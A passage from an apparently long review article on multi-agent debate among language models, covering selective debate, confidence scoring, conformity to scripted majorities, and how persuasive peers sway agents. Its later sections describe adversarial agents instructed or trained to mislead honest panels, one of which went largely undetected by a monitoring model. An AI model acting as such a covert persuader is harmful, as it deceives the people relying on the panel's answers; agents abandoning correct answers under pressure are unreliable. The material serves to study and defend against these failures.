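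Instructing agents to be honest has limits. When Mansuri and colleagues made agents running on four models state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini gained, because agents on the other three already did. The models that reason before answering had a different weakness, tending to disclose the notes that supported their own choice, as in the six-to-three case above. GPT-4o-mini disclosed more of the decisive notes and gained more from discussion, although it is the weaker model. This is a good reason to ask every agent for evidence against the leading option, as the exchange stage does.

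### More varied first answers

When all the agents have the same facts, debate can still help if at least one starts with the right answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make this more likely by sampling ten first answers instead of five, then starting the debate with a set of five that includes as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

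The selection also discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose seven of the ten samples for the party-venue problem are 10, and the others are 8, 6 and 20. The debate then starts with two 10s and one of each wrong answer, so the agents can't tell that 10 was by far the most common answer. The researchers prove that varied first answers make debate more successful, but the proof assumes that debates with more distinct answers succeed at least as often as those with fewer. In their data, the correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

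### Confidence that tracks correctness

Their second change is to have every agent attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. Models tend to report high confidence even when they are wrong, so the researchers retrain the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs more than others. If $w$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the score is proportional to

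$$z \log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)$$

An agent that is right 70% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 0.7. If it states 0.9, the penalties for confident mistakes outweigh the extra reward for right answers. Training also rewards the agent for answering correctly after it reads the other agents' confidence scores, so that it learns to use them.

Such scores can get around the theorem by Choi and colleagues that debate leaves the average belief unchanged. In the urn model behind that theorem, every answer adds one ball. In the table, each answer instead adds an amount equal to its stated confidence. The table uses the same five agents as before, with starting counts of 3 and 2 and therefore a belief of 0.6.

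| Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Expected belief after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.54 |

If right answers come with higher confidence, the expected belief in them rises every round (a submartingale). Agents that are equally confident in everything gain nothing from exchanging confidence scores. In the last row, agents are surest when they are wrong, so debate makes the panel less accurate. This can happen on a misleading question even if the scores are well calibrated on average, so an operator should check them on the kind of question the panel will face.

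The next table averages the results over the six benchmarks in the study, which cover school mathematics, common sense, general knowledge and science.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent vote of five | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| The same, with training but no confidence scores | 74.0% | 70.0% |
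| Debate with confidence scores only | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with varied first answers and confidence scores | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The full method beat the vote on every benchmark with both models, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. That is better than ordinary debate did, but the full method generates about 30 answers per question and the vote only five. It also uses a model trained on four of the six benchmarks, while the voters are untrained. The fourth row controls for the training, and with Llama it accounts for more than half of the gain. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a vote among 30 answers or among trained agents, which would show more clearly what the exchange adds.

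### Debating only some questions

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes a system that labels how arguments relate to one another. Debating every case improved 249 labels and worsened 236. Debate became useful when the system used it only for the 14% of cases where the system was least certain.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, decide from a single agent's reply whether to start a debate:

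1. The agent explains its answer, argues for a plausible alternative, and then gives a final answer with a confidence score for each side.
2. A program measures 41 features of the question and the reply, such as readability and the number of hedging words.
3. A small neural network turns the features and the confidence score into a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.7, three agents debate the question. Otherwise the first answer stands.

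The researchers trained the network on two question sets and tested it on six others. Wrong answers often had confidence scores as high as right ones, so the features are meant to detect hesitation that the score doesn't reflect.

Yoa and colleagues use the model's token probabilities instead. In their method, LASE, a leader answers alone and the software checks only the tokens of the final answer. If the model gave any of them a low probability, or spread its probability over many alternatives, a second agent criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, a third agent offers hints, and then a fourth acts as an expert adviser. The process stops as soon as the leader's answer looks certain. LASE works only with models whose providers reveal token probabilities.

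Both groups tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. The vote is among five answers in the iMAD rows and seven in the LASE rows.

| Questions | One agent | Vote | Full debate | Selective debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam, iMAD | 76.6% (650) | 77.3% (3,500) | 81.9% (4,000) | 82.0% (1,300) |
| General knowledge, iMAD | 86.8% (760) | 88.2% (3,800) | 89.5% (3,300) | 89.2% (1,000) |
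| School word problems, iMAD | 71.3% (620) | 74.5% (3,600) | 76.4% (3,400) | 84.8% (1,000) |
| Reworded school problems, LASE | 88.4% (400) | 91.2% (2,600) | 88.6% (5,600) | 93.4% (400) |
| Competition mathematics, LASE | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |

On the school word problems, iMAD gained accuracy by avoiding most of the debates that would have spoiled a correct answer. Debating every problem corrected 19.1% of the answers and spoiled 14.0%. iMAD debated only 22% of the problems, but these included most of the ones that debate would correct, so it still corrected 16.2% of the answers and spoiled only 2.7%.

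The savings are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. Fan and colleagues ran their agents at temperature 0 by default. If they did the same for the vote, its five samples would hardly have differed, which would explain why it added so little. Their 71.3% for one agent on school word problems is also suspiciously low, given that Yoa and colleagues got 88.4% from the same model on reworded versions. A 512-token limit on each reply may have cut some solutions short. On competition mathematics, LASE beat a vote of seven by less than a point, at about a fifth of the cost.

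Neither method can catch an error that gives no sign of doubt. On general-knowledge questions, iMAD skipped about as many useful debates as it started. Many of these questions were short and factual, and the wrong answers often sounded fluent and confident. In the calibration test for LASE, even the answers with the highest token probabilities were wrong 14.5% of the time. Yoa and colleagues argue that debate would seldom fix such errors, because supporting agents that run on the same model tend to share the leader's blind spots. In their tests with GPT-4.1-mini, doubling the share of debated questions from 21% to 43% raised accuracy only from 74.1% to 75.1%.

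### Who reads whom

If each of $n$ agents reads every other agent's latest message in each of $T$ rounds, the group reads $Tn(n-1)$ messages, or 40 for five agents and two rounds. In LASE, the leader exchanges messages with one other agent at a time, so two rounds involve four readings regardless of how many agents are available.

Small debates seem to be about as accurate as larger ones. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes debates between two agents on different models, where adding more debaters gave similar accuracy but took much more computation. Dropping messages that are unlikely to help can also reduce computation. *SVR-MAD* (2026) rates agents by whether they keep their answer after reading the others' messages, and used up to 61% fewer tokens than the most accurate rival debate method without losing accuracy. But an agent can also keep a wrong answer because it rarely changes its answers,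 so this rating needs testing on the task.

Whether agents should speak in turn or all at once depends on which model makes the decision. In one of the *TeamGym* experiments, a separate model read the discussion and decided. Qwen3 models did better when the agents had spoken in turn, while GPT-5.5 did best when they had all written at once. Agents that speak later can combine facts from earlier messages, but they can also repeat earlier mistakes. Adding correct combinations to the discussion raised success by 15 to 18 points for the Qwen3 deciders but only 6 to 8 points for GPT-5.5. A strong decider can combine the facts itself, so it gains less from letting agents read one another's messages first.

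Agents with nothing relevant to add should stay silent. On tax questions, Park and colleagues gave some agents long documents that contained none of the facts needed. The panel was right 21% of the time with these agents' messages in the record and 69% of the time without them, although the messages with the needed facts were the same. A coordinator that questions agents one by one can end up with too little information, because a narrow question may bring out only some of what an agent knows. It is safer to ask each agent for everything relevant and let it stay silent if it has nothing.

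### How many rounds

More rounds don't reliably help. GPT-4.1 groups on three HiddenBench tasks were right 11% of the time after five rounds, 20% after ten, 23% after fifteen and 13% after twenty. Three tasks are too few to show exactly where accuracy peaks, but Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B generally improved when the number of rounds rose from two to ten, while results for other models were inconsistent. Kaesberg and colleagues had found that performance declined slightly with more rounds.

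A stopping rule is therefore more useful than a fixed number of rounds. In *HCP-MAD*, a debate ends when the two agents agree or when they keep swapping answers, and in the second case the question goes to a further stage. When agents hold different facts, the debate must last long enough for them to share those facts. An agent with three private notes needs three rounds if it may reveal only one per round, but one round if it is asked for all three at once.

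### Reasons or only answers

Exchanging answers without reasons takes little communication. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) considers a version in which agents with private information send one another only the actions they propose. For this to work, agents would have to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret that of others. This would not help in the hiring example, because all three agents would recommend the same candidate and never learn why they should doubt that choice.

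When all the agents have the same facts, there is less reason to have them share more. Kaesberg and colleagues got one of their larger gains by letting agents see one another's solutions without further discussion. A solution usually includes its working, which the other agents can check.

Messages can be short. When Park and colleagues raised the limit per message from 32 to 128 tokens, GPT-5.5 agents' scores on two sets of legal questions rose from 55% to 79%, but raising it to 256 tokens brought no further gain. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) describes a debate that drops some messages and cuts off unusually long ones in the first two rounds. It reached 63.0% accuracy, against 60.7% for the full debate under the same length limits. It also beat a method that combines 14 independent samples by half a percentage point, at a lower cost.

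## Why agents abandon correct answers

A message detailed enough to correct a peer's mistake can also pass on a mistake. In the bad outcome of the party-venue debate, agent A gave up its correct answer of 10 after reading two honest but mistaken solutions.

A could have switched for any of three reasons:

- It used the other answers as evidence. Two solvers are less likely to slip than one, so its own calculation was probably at fault.
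- It deferred to numbers, and would have adopted the majority's answer even if that answer told it nothing.
- B's argument persuaded it. Dividing 200 by 25 gives a whole number, and B explained the step fluently.

Knowing why an agent abandoned a correct answer helps an operator decide what to fix. Changing an answer in response to evidence is often sensible. If the agent deferred to the majority, the operator has a reason to hide how many agents chose each answer. If another agent's argument persuaded it, there is reason to check that argument.

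Asking an agent why it switched isn't a reliable way to find the cause. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) questioned two models about 514 answers that other agents had swayed. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. Researchers therefore write the peers' messages themselves and change one thing at a time. If an agent switches when its peers give only the letter of their answer, their arguments can't be the cause, because they gave none. If a meaningless label on the peers changes the agent's answer, something other than evidence is influencing it. If a single peer can change the answer, the cause isn't a majority.

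### When giving way is sensible

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and three agents each have an independent 70% chance of being right. One agent finds that the other two both chose the opposite answer. Because all three are equally reliable, its own answer and one peer's answer cancel out, and the other peer's answer leaves a 70% chance that it is wrong. It should switch, even though it will give up a right answer in 30% of such cases.

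If the two peers always make the same mistakes, they count as one, and the odds are even. When six independent peers disagree with the agent, the odds against it are about 69 to 1, but if their errors are so correlated that the six count as only two independent peers, the odds are roughly 7 to 3. An agent can't tell from a transcript how correlated its peers' errors are, so it can easily give a unanimous panel far too much weight.

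In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), agents did best on a fact-checking test when they deferred partly to their peers. Seven agents judged 448 claims, and a formula set how much weight each agent gave its own answer relative to its peers' answers. When all the agents were connected, GPT-4o panels were right 74% of the time if agents counted only their peers' answers, 80% if they counted only their own, and 85% if they gave their own answer three times the weight of each peer's. With that 3-to-1 weighting, and if all agents are equally confident, an agent changes its answer only when at least five of its six peers disagree with it. The difference between 80% and 85% may be noise, since the researchers report only that their standard errors were below 9 points.

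### Honest panels that talk themselves out of the answer

Wynn and colleagues' panels did worst on common-sense questions, where all ten lost accuracy after debate. On general knowledge questions (MMLU), debate lowered the vote's accuracy in seven of the ten panels, and on school word problems it raised accuracy in six. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for five of the panels.

| Panel | General knowledge | School word problems |
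|---|---|---|
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral-7B | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One of each | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

In many panels, accuracy kept falling in the second round. Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and most agents that started wrong stayed wrong. An agent was most likely to drop a right answer when no peer shared it. Deference could explain this pattern, but an agent that is alone with the right answer is also probably facing a hard question, and might have changed its answer even without its peers' influence.

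Agents following the majority can't explain much of the fall in the vote's accuracy. If two agents are right and one is wrong, an agent that follows the majority stays right. A panel of three loses a correct majority only if an agent in that majority changes its answer, which it must do for some other reason. A wrong argument may have persuaded it, or it may have answered differently just because the program asked again. Some of the losses may also come from the program failing to read answers, since three Mistral agents fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on four-option general-knowledge questions, where guessing scores 25%.

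An agent may abandon a correct answer even when it can check it. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models judge whether a student's solution was correct, with the reference answer in the prompt. When three copies of Qwen3-4B started out divided, wrong arguments from its peers swayed a correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. *SLMJURY* attributes this to the step in which agents criticise one another's verdicts. Because the verdicts are only yes or no, the agents have little to examine except how firmly the others hold them. The overall loss was small, from 87.8% for one agent to 87.0% for the debate, presumably because debates that began in agreement stopped at once.

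Debate did far better on puzzles whose steps agents could check. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used a game in which knights tell the truth, knaves lie, spies may do either, and the agents must work out who is who. Three agents discussed one character at a time. The share of puzzles they solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. Part of that gain may come from the extra reasoning the discussion required, which a single agent might have done alone.

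The weaker agents still followed the group. When Gemini 2.5 Flash began a round sharing a wrong answer with the majority, it switched to the right answer by the end of the round 34.4% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 30.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, only 3.6%. These rates measure how often agents corrected a mistake they shared with the majority, not how often they abandoned a correct answer. Agents that began a round in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time.

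### Planted majorities

To measure directly how much a majority sways a model, researchers script the other agents' answers. BenchForm, a test by Weng and colleagues, has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model first answers each question alone. In a separate conversation, it answers again after six other agents have all given the same answer, right or wrong.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) also used six peers, but kept the model's first answer in the conversation and then asked the model to reconsider. The peers gave answers without reasons. The table compares the two studies.

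| Model | Study | Right alone, wrong after a wrong majority | Wrong alone, right after a right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Weng and colleagues | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | Weng and colleagues | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Weng and colleagues | 14.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weng and colleagues | 35.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Weng and colleagues | 10.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qu and colleagues | 95.5% | 98.2% |
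| Llama 3.1 8B | Qu and colleagues | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Qu and colleagues | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qu and colleagues | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it. Compared with a divided group of peers, a wrong majority raised the rate of harmful revisions by 47 percentage points, from 15.6% to 62.9%, while a right majority raised the rate of corrective ones by only 19, from 32.7% to 51.5%. But the right answer already led in the divided group, where three members gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Replacing that group with a unanimously right one is therefore a smaller change than replacing it with a unanimously wrong one. The final rates are much closer together than the increases. The researchers also point out that questions a model gets wrong alone are harder on average. In BenchForm,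 most models moved more readily towards the right answer than away from it.

Whether a misleading majority does net harm also depends on how often it occurs. In the 686 two-to-one splits that He and colleagues collected for Minority Sentinel, the dissenter was right 175 times and wrong 511 times. If dissenters gave way at the rates Qu and colleagues measured, about 110 would lose a right answer and about 263 would gain one, so agents would be more accurate on average. The outcome of the vote would never change, since the dissenter was already outvoted. But when a dissenter gave way, the recorded vote would be unanimous and would no longer warn of a possible error.

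Llama 3.1 8B appears in both halves of the table, and a wrong majority misled it more than twice as often in one study as in the other. The questions and prompts differ, so the reason is unclear. But the higher rate comes from the test in which the model could see its own earlier answer, so committing to an answer first does not reliably protect a model. Simply being asked again also makes models change some answers. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, Llama still changed its answer 44% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B 7% of the time.

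Agents can abandon correct answers more often when they see how their peers answered earlier questions. In one BenchForm condition, the peers answer several questions correctly and then all get the last one wrong. Five large models, including GPT-4o, then got 31% of the questions they could answer correctly alone wrong, compared with 24% without that history. In another condition, the peers are wrong several times and then right. The five models gave wrong answers to 47% of the questions they could answer correctly alone, even though every peer was now giving the right answer. The models were not told which earlier answers were correct. They apparently treated the group as unreliable and rejected its answer even though it matched their own.

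### Asch's experiment with language models

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all named the same wrong line. Participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted the experiment to test twelve open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks that ranged from a text version of the lines to science questions and logic puzzles. Seven scripted peers gave the same wrong letter without explanation. The study counted only questions that the model had answered correctly alone.

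On average, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This doesn't show that they are generally more independent than people, because Asch's participants found his task trivially easy. On a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, which small models find hard, five of the twelve models adopted the wrong answer more than 32% of the time.

Within each model, conformity was highest on the hardest tasks. An agent that uses its peers' answers as evidence should behave this way, since its own answer is less reliable when it is unsure. Another possible explanation is that more of the correct answers on hard tasks are lucky guesses, so a model that switches is more often dropping a guess than abandoning something it knew.

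Experiments with allies, peers who give the right answer, more clearly distinguish the effect of evidence from the effect of how many peers give an answer. In Asch's experiments on people, one ally among the actors cut conformity from 32% to about 5.5%. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer as the number of allies among the seven peers grew.

| Model size | No allies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
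|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 4 billion or less | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |

Each additional ally weakens the case for the wrong answer, so an agent weighing evidence should conform less each time. The large models did, but smaller ones conformed slightly more with one ally and gave up the wrong answer only when it was close to losing its majority, as if they were counting votes. Weng and colleagues saw something similar in a larger model, Qwen2-72B, whose conformity in one condition rose from about 30% to 40% when there was a single dissenter. One honest dissenter may therefore do little to protect the other members of a panel.

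### Trusting their own kind

Soffer and colleagues also told the models which group each peer belonged to. One division was arbitrary, with peers labeled Group Blue or Group Green. The table shows how often models adopted a unanimous wrong answer. Without any labels, the rate was 13.3%.

| Division | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
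| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The effect of belonging to the same model family and the small drop for a human majority could both be chance. The other results are strong evidence that models don't weigh answers only by how likely they are to be right, because being in Group Green doesn't make an agent more likely to be right. People show the same bias more strongly. In a 1990 version of the experiment with human participants, conformity was 58% with the participant's own group and 8% with the other.

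When one peer from the other group gave the correct answer, the model's conformity with its own group's wrong majority rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the three divisions. This could matter on a panel that mixes companies' models or includes a human reviewer, if the prompt identifies each participant. Labels that suggest reliability had a larger effect, with conformity reaching 35.8% when the prompt described the model and the wrong majority as safety-certified and the one correct peer as uncertified.

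These rates come from models that had to answer with a single letter. When the models could reason first, conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the group effects disappeared.

### One persuasive peer

A single peer can also talk an agent out of a right answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) took general-knowledge questions that one model had answered correctly and had a second model argue for a wrong answer. Some persuaders were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they reply. Sending that chain of thought with the argument raised the persuasion rate by 21 points on average.

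The researchers then replaced the chain of thought with other text, to find out whether its logic was responsible.

| Sent along with the argument | Listeners persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own chain of thought | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
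| Another model's chain of thought on the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the gain in persuasiveness seems to come from length and repetition. Borrowed reasoning, which may have contradicted the persuader's conclusion, made the message less convincing than no reasoning, so content still matters somewhat. The right answer was always option A and the wrong one option D, so a listener's preference for certain letters could have shifted all of these rates.

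Whether an agent abandoned a correct answer depended more on the listening model than on the persuader. Weaker models changed their answers more often, but stronger persuaders had little advantage over weaker ones. Listeners that reasoned before replying were harder to mislead, by 3 points when the persuader did not share its chain of thought and by 10 when it did. In a panel of weak and strong models, the weak ones are therefore the most likely to change their answers, but they can also mislead the strong ones.

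These results are a reason to limit message length and to keep agents from sharing raw chains of thought. But a tight limit can also cut off a fact or a step that would have corrected another agent, as the tightest limit seems to have done in Park and colleagues' legal panels.

Most of the models in these experiments are much less capable than those of late 2026. Larger models resisted wrong majorities better in both BenchForm and the study by Soffer and colleagues, and the GPT-5.6 agents that Qian tested on opinion questions rarely changed their answers. But an agent that rarely changes its answer will also miss corrections. Llama 3.1 70B resisted wrong majorities better than any other model in BenchForm, at 9.2%, but accepted a right majority's correction only 12% of the time.

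### Remedies and what they cost

Telling agents to aim for correct answers doesn't seem to stop them from abandoning those answers. Wynn and colleagues gave their agents a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise it. Changes from a correct answer to a wrong one did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

Telling agents to think independently works better, but it also makes them resist good advice. Weng and colleagues replaced the usual "helpful assistant" instruction with descriptions of an independent thinker. They took the questions each model could answer alone and measured the share it still got right in both conditions with a history. That share rose from 29% to 40% for Llama 3 70B and from 58% to 69% for Qwen2-72B. Both models also became less likely to accept a right answer from a unanimous group.

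Asking an agent to double-check its answer has less predictable effects. When Weng and colleagues did this with Llama 3 70B, its error rate when previously reliable peers gave wrong answers fell from 44% to 23%. The same request raised Qwen2-72B's rate from 31% to 45%, because the model tended to drop its own answer for the majority's. In tests by Qu and colleagues, a reflection step made models less likely to change their answers in either direction.

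Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity in the study by Soffer and colleagues. But every majority in that study was wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the models would have rejected a correct one. Qu and colleagues tested both harmful revisions, from right to wrong answers, and useful ones, from wrong to right. They found that reasoning reduced harmful revisions only when all the peers were wrong, and concluded that neither reasoning nor reflection reliably prevents harmful revisions while keeping the useful ones.

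Removing names, model families and job titles from the messages is easy, and it stops agents from giving extra weight to their own group or to impressive labels. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, calling one member of a divided group something like "team leader" raised harmful revisions from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered corrective ones, so dropping such a title would have had no downside. But if a label reflects a measured record of accuracy, hiding it discards evidence. The operator can still use that record to weight the votes without showing it to the agents.

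Instructions that make agents harder to persuade do not necessarily make the panel more accurate than an independent vote. If A, B and C had all refused to change their answers, as instructed, the panel would still have returned 8, as it did in the independent vote. To beat that vote, agents have to yield to good arguments more often than to bad ones, and none of these instructions has reliably made them do so.

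Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting agents' first answers privately, which protects the vote but doesn't stop agents from abandoning correct answers during the debate. If the operator counts only those first answers, conformity and persuasion can't affect the result, but the panel loses every correction the debate would have made. The operator would lose fewer corrections by keeping the votes from before and after the debate and reviewing only the questions on which they differ. A person or a separate model can then check the argument that changed the vote, for example by confirming whether the winning calculation includes the food.

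## What one adversarial agent can do to a debate

If an honest but mistaken peer can talk an agent out of a right answer, an adversarial peer may be able to as well. In the party-venue debate, for example, an adversarial B would argue for 8 whatever the others said. Like every other member, B controls only its one message per round and its one ballot. It can't change the question, alter the other agents' instructions or count the votes. The other agents get no warning to distrust it.

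An adversarial agent can harm the group's decision by casting its own vote, which it could also do if the agents voted independently, and by persuading other agents to vote its way. Some studies count both effects and others count only persuasion, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

### The first systematic test

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) set up a panel of three agents running on the same model, gave one a wrong answer and told it to convince the other two. The agents first answered alone, then exchanged replies twice and took a majority vote that included the adversary. The researchers tested five models on four sets of 100 questions, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The table shows averages across the four sets.

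| Model | Honest agents, before debate | Honest agents, after | Vote, before debate | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 73% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 31% | 47% | 23% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 53% | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 49% | 35% | 41% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 26% | 37% | 18% |

With four of the five models, the debate made the damage much worse. With GPT-4o, the accuracy of the vote hardly changed, and on the legal questions it even rose from 58% to 67%. But the adversary also ran on GPT-4o, and it did not reliably follow its instructions. Its first answer was right on 11% to 33% of the questions, depending on the set, even though its instructions supplied a wrong answer. When the researchers gave it more persuasive arguments, the accuracy of the vote on common misconceptions fell by 5 points during the debate instead of rising by 2.6.

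Honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back, even in debates of up to nine rounds about common misconceptions. Larger panels, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but lost accuracy from round to round at a similar rate.

*When Collaboration Fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026), published in *Scientific Reports*, examined the same threat. A later study, *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reproduced the persuaders from this article and the 2024 study and tested each against the same three honest agents. The two persuaders were about equally effective, lowering the agents' accuracy from 68.9% without an adversary to 57.8% with the 2024 persuader and 56.4% with the one from *Scientific Reports*.

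In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader received misleading advice from one adviser. Whether the leader accepted the wrong solution depended on its instructions, the task, and the number, order and even names of the agents.

### What the same agent could do in a plain vote

In an independent vote, the adversary can't change anyone else's ballot. If the panel has $n$ members, $n$ is odd, and each honest agent is right with probability $p$ independently of the others, a right majority now needs $(n+1)/2$ right answers from only $n-1$ agents:

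$$P'_n = \sum_{m=(n+1)/2}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{n-1-m}$$

For three agents this is simply $p^2$, because both honest agents have to be right. With $p = 0.8$, the adversary's ballot costs the following:

| Members | All honest | One hostile | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 25.6 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 12.3 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% | 6.6 |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 3.7 |

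A panel of three is a poor choice if one member may be hostile, even if the agents vote without debating. The table assumes the worst case, in which every honest mistake supports the adversary's answer. The adversary's vote decides fewer questions if the honest agents' mistakes are spread over many answers, or if the two honest agents nearly always agree and so outvote it.

Amayuelas and colleagues report that an adversary lowered a panel's accuracy by 10 to almost 40 points compared with an honest debate, but part of that drop comes from the adversary's own vote. With GPT-3.5, a single honest agent was right 56% of the time, while a panel that included the adversary was right 47% of the time when it voted before debating. Accuracy fell another 24 points during the debate.

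Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. Their misleading agent was honest but had read a false passage about the question. They compared a debate among three agents with a majority vote among three independent answers, and gave the passage to the same number of agents in both. With one misinformed agent, debate was not significantly more accurate than the vote for any of three open models (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B). On moral questions, debates that ended in a vote were 7 to 12 points less accurate than the vote among independent answers. Debate helped only when two or all three agents had read the false passage, and then by up to 24 points. Agents that discuss the question can sometimes correct a misinformed majority, which a vote can't do.

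The misinformed agent did more harm because it disagreed more often, with 50% to 93% of its peers' answers, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. It wasn't unusually persuasive, since uninformed agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than any other dissenting peer's. A hostile agent that always supports a wrong answer has the same advantage, even if it argues no better than anyone else.

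### A persuader trained for the purpose

The adversaries in the earliest tests were ordinary models with hostile instructions, but Ju and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade other agents. It joined three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and larger model. Instructions made one of the honest agents suggestible and the other two neutral. The four agents debated each of 400 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds, and the researchers ran each debate three times. They scored only the honest agents' final answers, so the adversary could lower the score only by changing those answers.

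| Adversary | Honest agents' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| The same small model, untrained | 61.0% |
| Strongest persuader from earlier work | 42.8% |
| Trained persuader | 25.4% |

A vote among only the honest agents would have done no better, because its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 25.6%. The adversary acted only through its messages, so it could not have affected a vote in which the agents answered without reading each other's messages. Honest agents were misled even on easy questions. When asked for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4, one correctly answered 10 but changed its answer to 12 after reading the adversary's message. A separate model that read the transcripts identified the adversary in only 13% of the debates.

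Some of the new persuader's lead over the earlier one comes from the choice of questions. The new persuader had trained on other questions from MMLU-Pro, while the earlier one had trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On 50 TruthfulQA questions that neither had seen, the two were about equally effective. On medical licensing questions, which were unfamiliar to both, the new persuader lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 33.7%, and the earlier one lowered it to 45.3%.

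Without further training, the persuader also cut the honest agents' accuracy on other kinds of questions, from 57.7% to 20.1% on graduate-level science and from 74.8% to 22.3% on logic. Rewording the honest agents' instructions changed little; their accuracy still fell to between 28% and 29%.

Whether it would work against other models in a debate is unknown. Ju and colleagues varied the model, the group size and the layout only in a separate game, in which agents start at different points on a line and try to meet at one of them. An adversary trained for the game was transferred to groups running on six other models:

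| Honest agents' model | Groups that met, no adversary | Groups that met, one adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 27% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 75% |

How well a group cooperated without an adversary didn't predict how well it resisted one. Groups of four to eight honest agents were all vulnerable. Within 20 rounds, the adversary lowered the share that met by 24 to 33 percentage points, and the gap remained after 50 rounds. The adversary did the most harm when it could message every other agent. It did no harm when it could message only one, although in one of the two layouts tested the honest agents almost never met anyway.

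Preventing a meeting is also a different task from spreading a wrong answer, because the adversary succeeds if any disagreement lasts. We therefore can't infer from the game how much a hostile agent would harm a Gemma or Llama panel in a debate about facts. The 25.4% result does show that a hostile agent can do much more harm than tests with prompted adversaries suggest, although retraining the honest agents to resist the persuader removed nearly all of the effect.

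### A newcomer that may be hostile

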